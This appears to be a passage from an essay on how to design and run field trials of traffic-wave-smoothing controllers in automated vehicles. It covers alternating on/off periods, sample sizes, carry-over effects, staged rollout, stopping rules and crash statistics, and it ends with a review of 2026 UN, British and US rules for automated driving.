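A better design compares two periods within the same morning. The AVs stay on the road throughout, and the team switches their controllers on for one period and off for the other. A coin toss decides which comes first, so neither condition always gets the busier half of rush hour. Weather, holidays and the day of the week affect both periods and mostly cancel out. In the off periods, people should drive the cars, because a comparison with factory ACC would show only which automated system is better.

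Suppose that, without any effect from the AVs, the difference in mean speed between the two periods in a pair has a standard deviation of 4 mph. Detecting a change of 1 mph then takes

$$(1.96+0.84)^2\times\frac{4^2}{1^2}\approx 126$$

pairs. A three-hour rush hour divided into half-hour periods holds three pairs, so the trial would take 42 mornings instead of more than 800.

The effects of one period carry over into the next because waves that the AVs shrank or started are still on the road after the team switches the controllers off. Waves travel upstream at 10 to 20 km/h, according to earlier studies that Ji and colleagues review, so a wave takes 20 to 40 minutes to cross the 6.75 km of road that the cameras film.

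If the true effect is 1 mph but builds up evenly over 20 minutes and fades just as slowly, a trial that alternates half-hour periods with and without the controller will measure an effect of only a third of a mile per hour. It would understate harms as well as benefits, so ignoring this carry-over could make a harmful controller look harmless.

The usual remedy is to wait for the effects of the previous period to clear. If each period lasts 90 minutes and the first 40 are discarded, only one pair fits in a morning. The trial then takes 126 mornings, or about six months of weekdays, if the 4 mph figure still holds. Even a 40-minute wait may be too short when traffic is bad, because a queue that forms at a bottleneck can last longer than a single wave takes to pass.

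Changes in habits carry over for much longer. A driver who has learned over several months that certain cars leave a gap worth moving into will move into it whether the controller is on or off. Both periods then contain the new behaviour, so comparing them does not reveal it. To detect it, a team would have to compare the road with a similar one without AVs over the same months, or introduce the AVs on several roads at different, randomly chosen dates.

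### Raising the number of AVs in stages

Starting with a few AVs and adding more limits the damage if something goes wrong, but the early stages provide little evidence about overall traffic. If AVs change the mean speed by 1 mph when they make up 4% of traffic, and the effect is proportional to their number, they change it by 0.25 mph at 1%. Detecting this smaller change takes 16 times as many pairs, or about 2,000. Early decisions to continue therefore have to be based on what happens close to each AV, such as how hard the driver behind brakes and how often people cut in.

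A team could start with a single AV followed by several drivers whose cars record their speed, then move to 1%, 2% and 4% of traffic. Each stage lets the team test something it couldn't at the previous one. At 1%, it can watch slowdowns travel through long lines of drivers outside the experiment. At higher shares, the fleet-wide problems described earlier can appear, such as a server fault that slows many cars at once. The team should also stay at each stage long enough for regular commuters to meet the AVs many times.

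The team should write its stopping rules before the trial begins, because people who have spent years on a controller will find reasons to continue. Some events should stop the trial at once, such as an AV standing still with a clear road ahead. Other problems develop gradually and need a statistical threshold, such as an increase in hard braking among drivers ten vehicles behind the AV.

Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If the team tests each week's data separately at the 5% level, a harmless controller has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks. Testing at the 0.5% level lowers this to about 5%, but also makes real harm harder to detect. For a trial on people who didn't volunteer, I would accept more false alarms, since a pause delays the team by a few weeks, while undetected harm affects everyone else.

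Crashes are too rare to serve as the main warning. Drivers in Michigan have about 3 crashes per million miles, according to figures used by Liu and colleagues. If 100 AVs each drive 50 miles a morning, they need 200 mornings to cover a million miles. Even if they had no crashes in that time, their true rate could be as high as 3 per million miles, at 95% confidence. Like the Waymo figures, this count includes only crashes that involve the AVs.

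### What the rules required in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The forum put the same requirements into two agreements, as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The rules were not yet in force in late 2026, and an official expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They don't cover systems that assist a human driver, so they probably wouldn't have applied to the Interstate 24 cars, which people steered.

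The rules require manufacturers to provide a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and a documented argument that the vehicle can drive safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after deployment. The rules rely more on this evidence than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A March 2026 draft said that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision" but set no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

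One paragraph of the draft UN Regulation relates more closely to a controller's influence on other drivers, because it concerns unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises changes that Britain proposed in April 2026 to the guidance on interpreting that paragraph. The changes would make clear that an automated vehicle may use slip roads, slow down for traffic lights and wait to turn across traffic, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed.

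That is sensible, since every vehicle affects others to some extent. But the list of examples doesn't include slowing down when the road ahead is clear, as a wave-smoothing car does. Its manufacturer could argue that the slowdown helps traffic as a whole, and a regulator could reply that the driver behind sees only an obstruction. Settling this would require measurements of delay and braking behind the car. The summaries of the rules and guidance mention neither a requirement to supply these measurements nor a limit they would have to meet. The rules may still change, since GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group plans at least two more rounds of amendments.

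Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally. This test concerns how the vehicle itself drives and doesn't explicitly cover traffic waves or delay among the drivers behind. Detailed rules under the Act could require more.

The United States voted for the UN rules under the agreement that doesn't oblige countries to accept each other's approvals, but the vote didn't make the rules US law. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had invited comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which placed no duty on manufacturers. US carmakers generally certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, without seeking approval first. A company that wanted to sell a wave-smoothing controller there would therefore not normally face a federal approval test that could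 check how the controller affects the tenth driver behind it.
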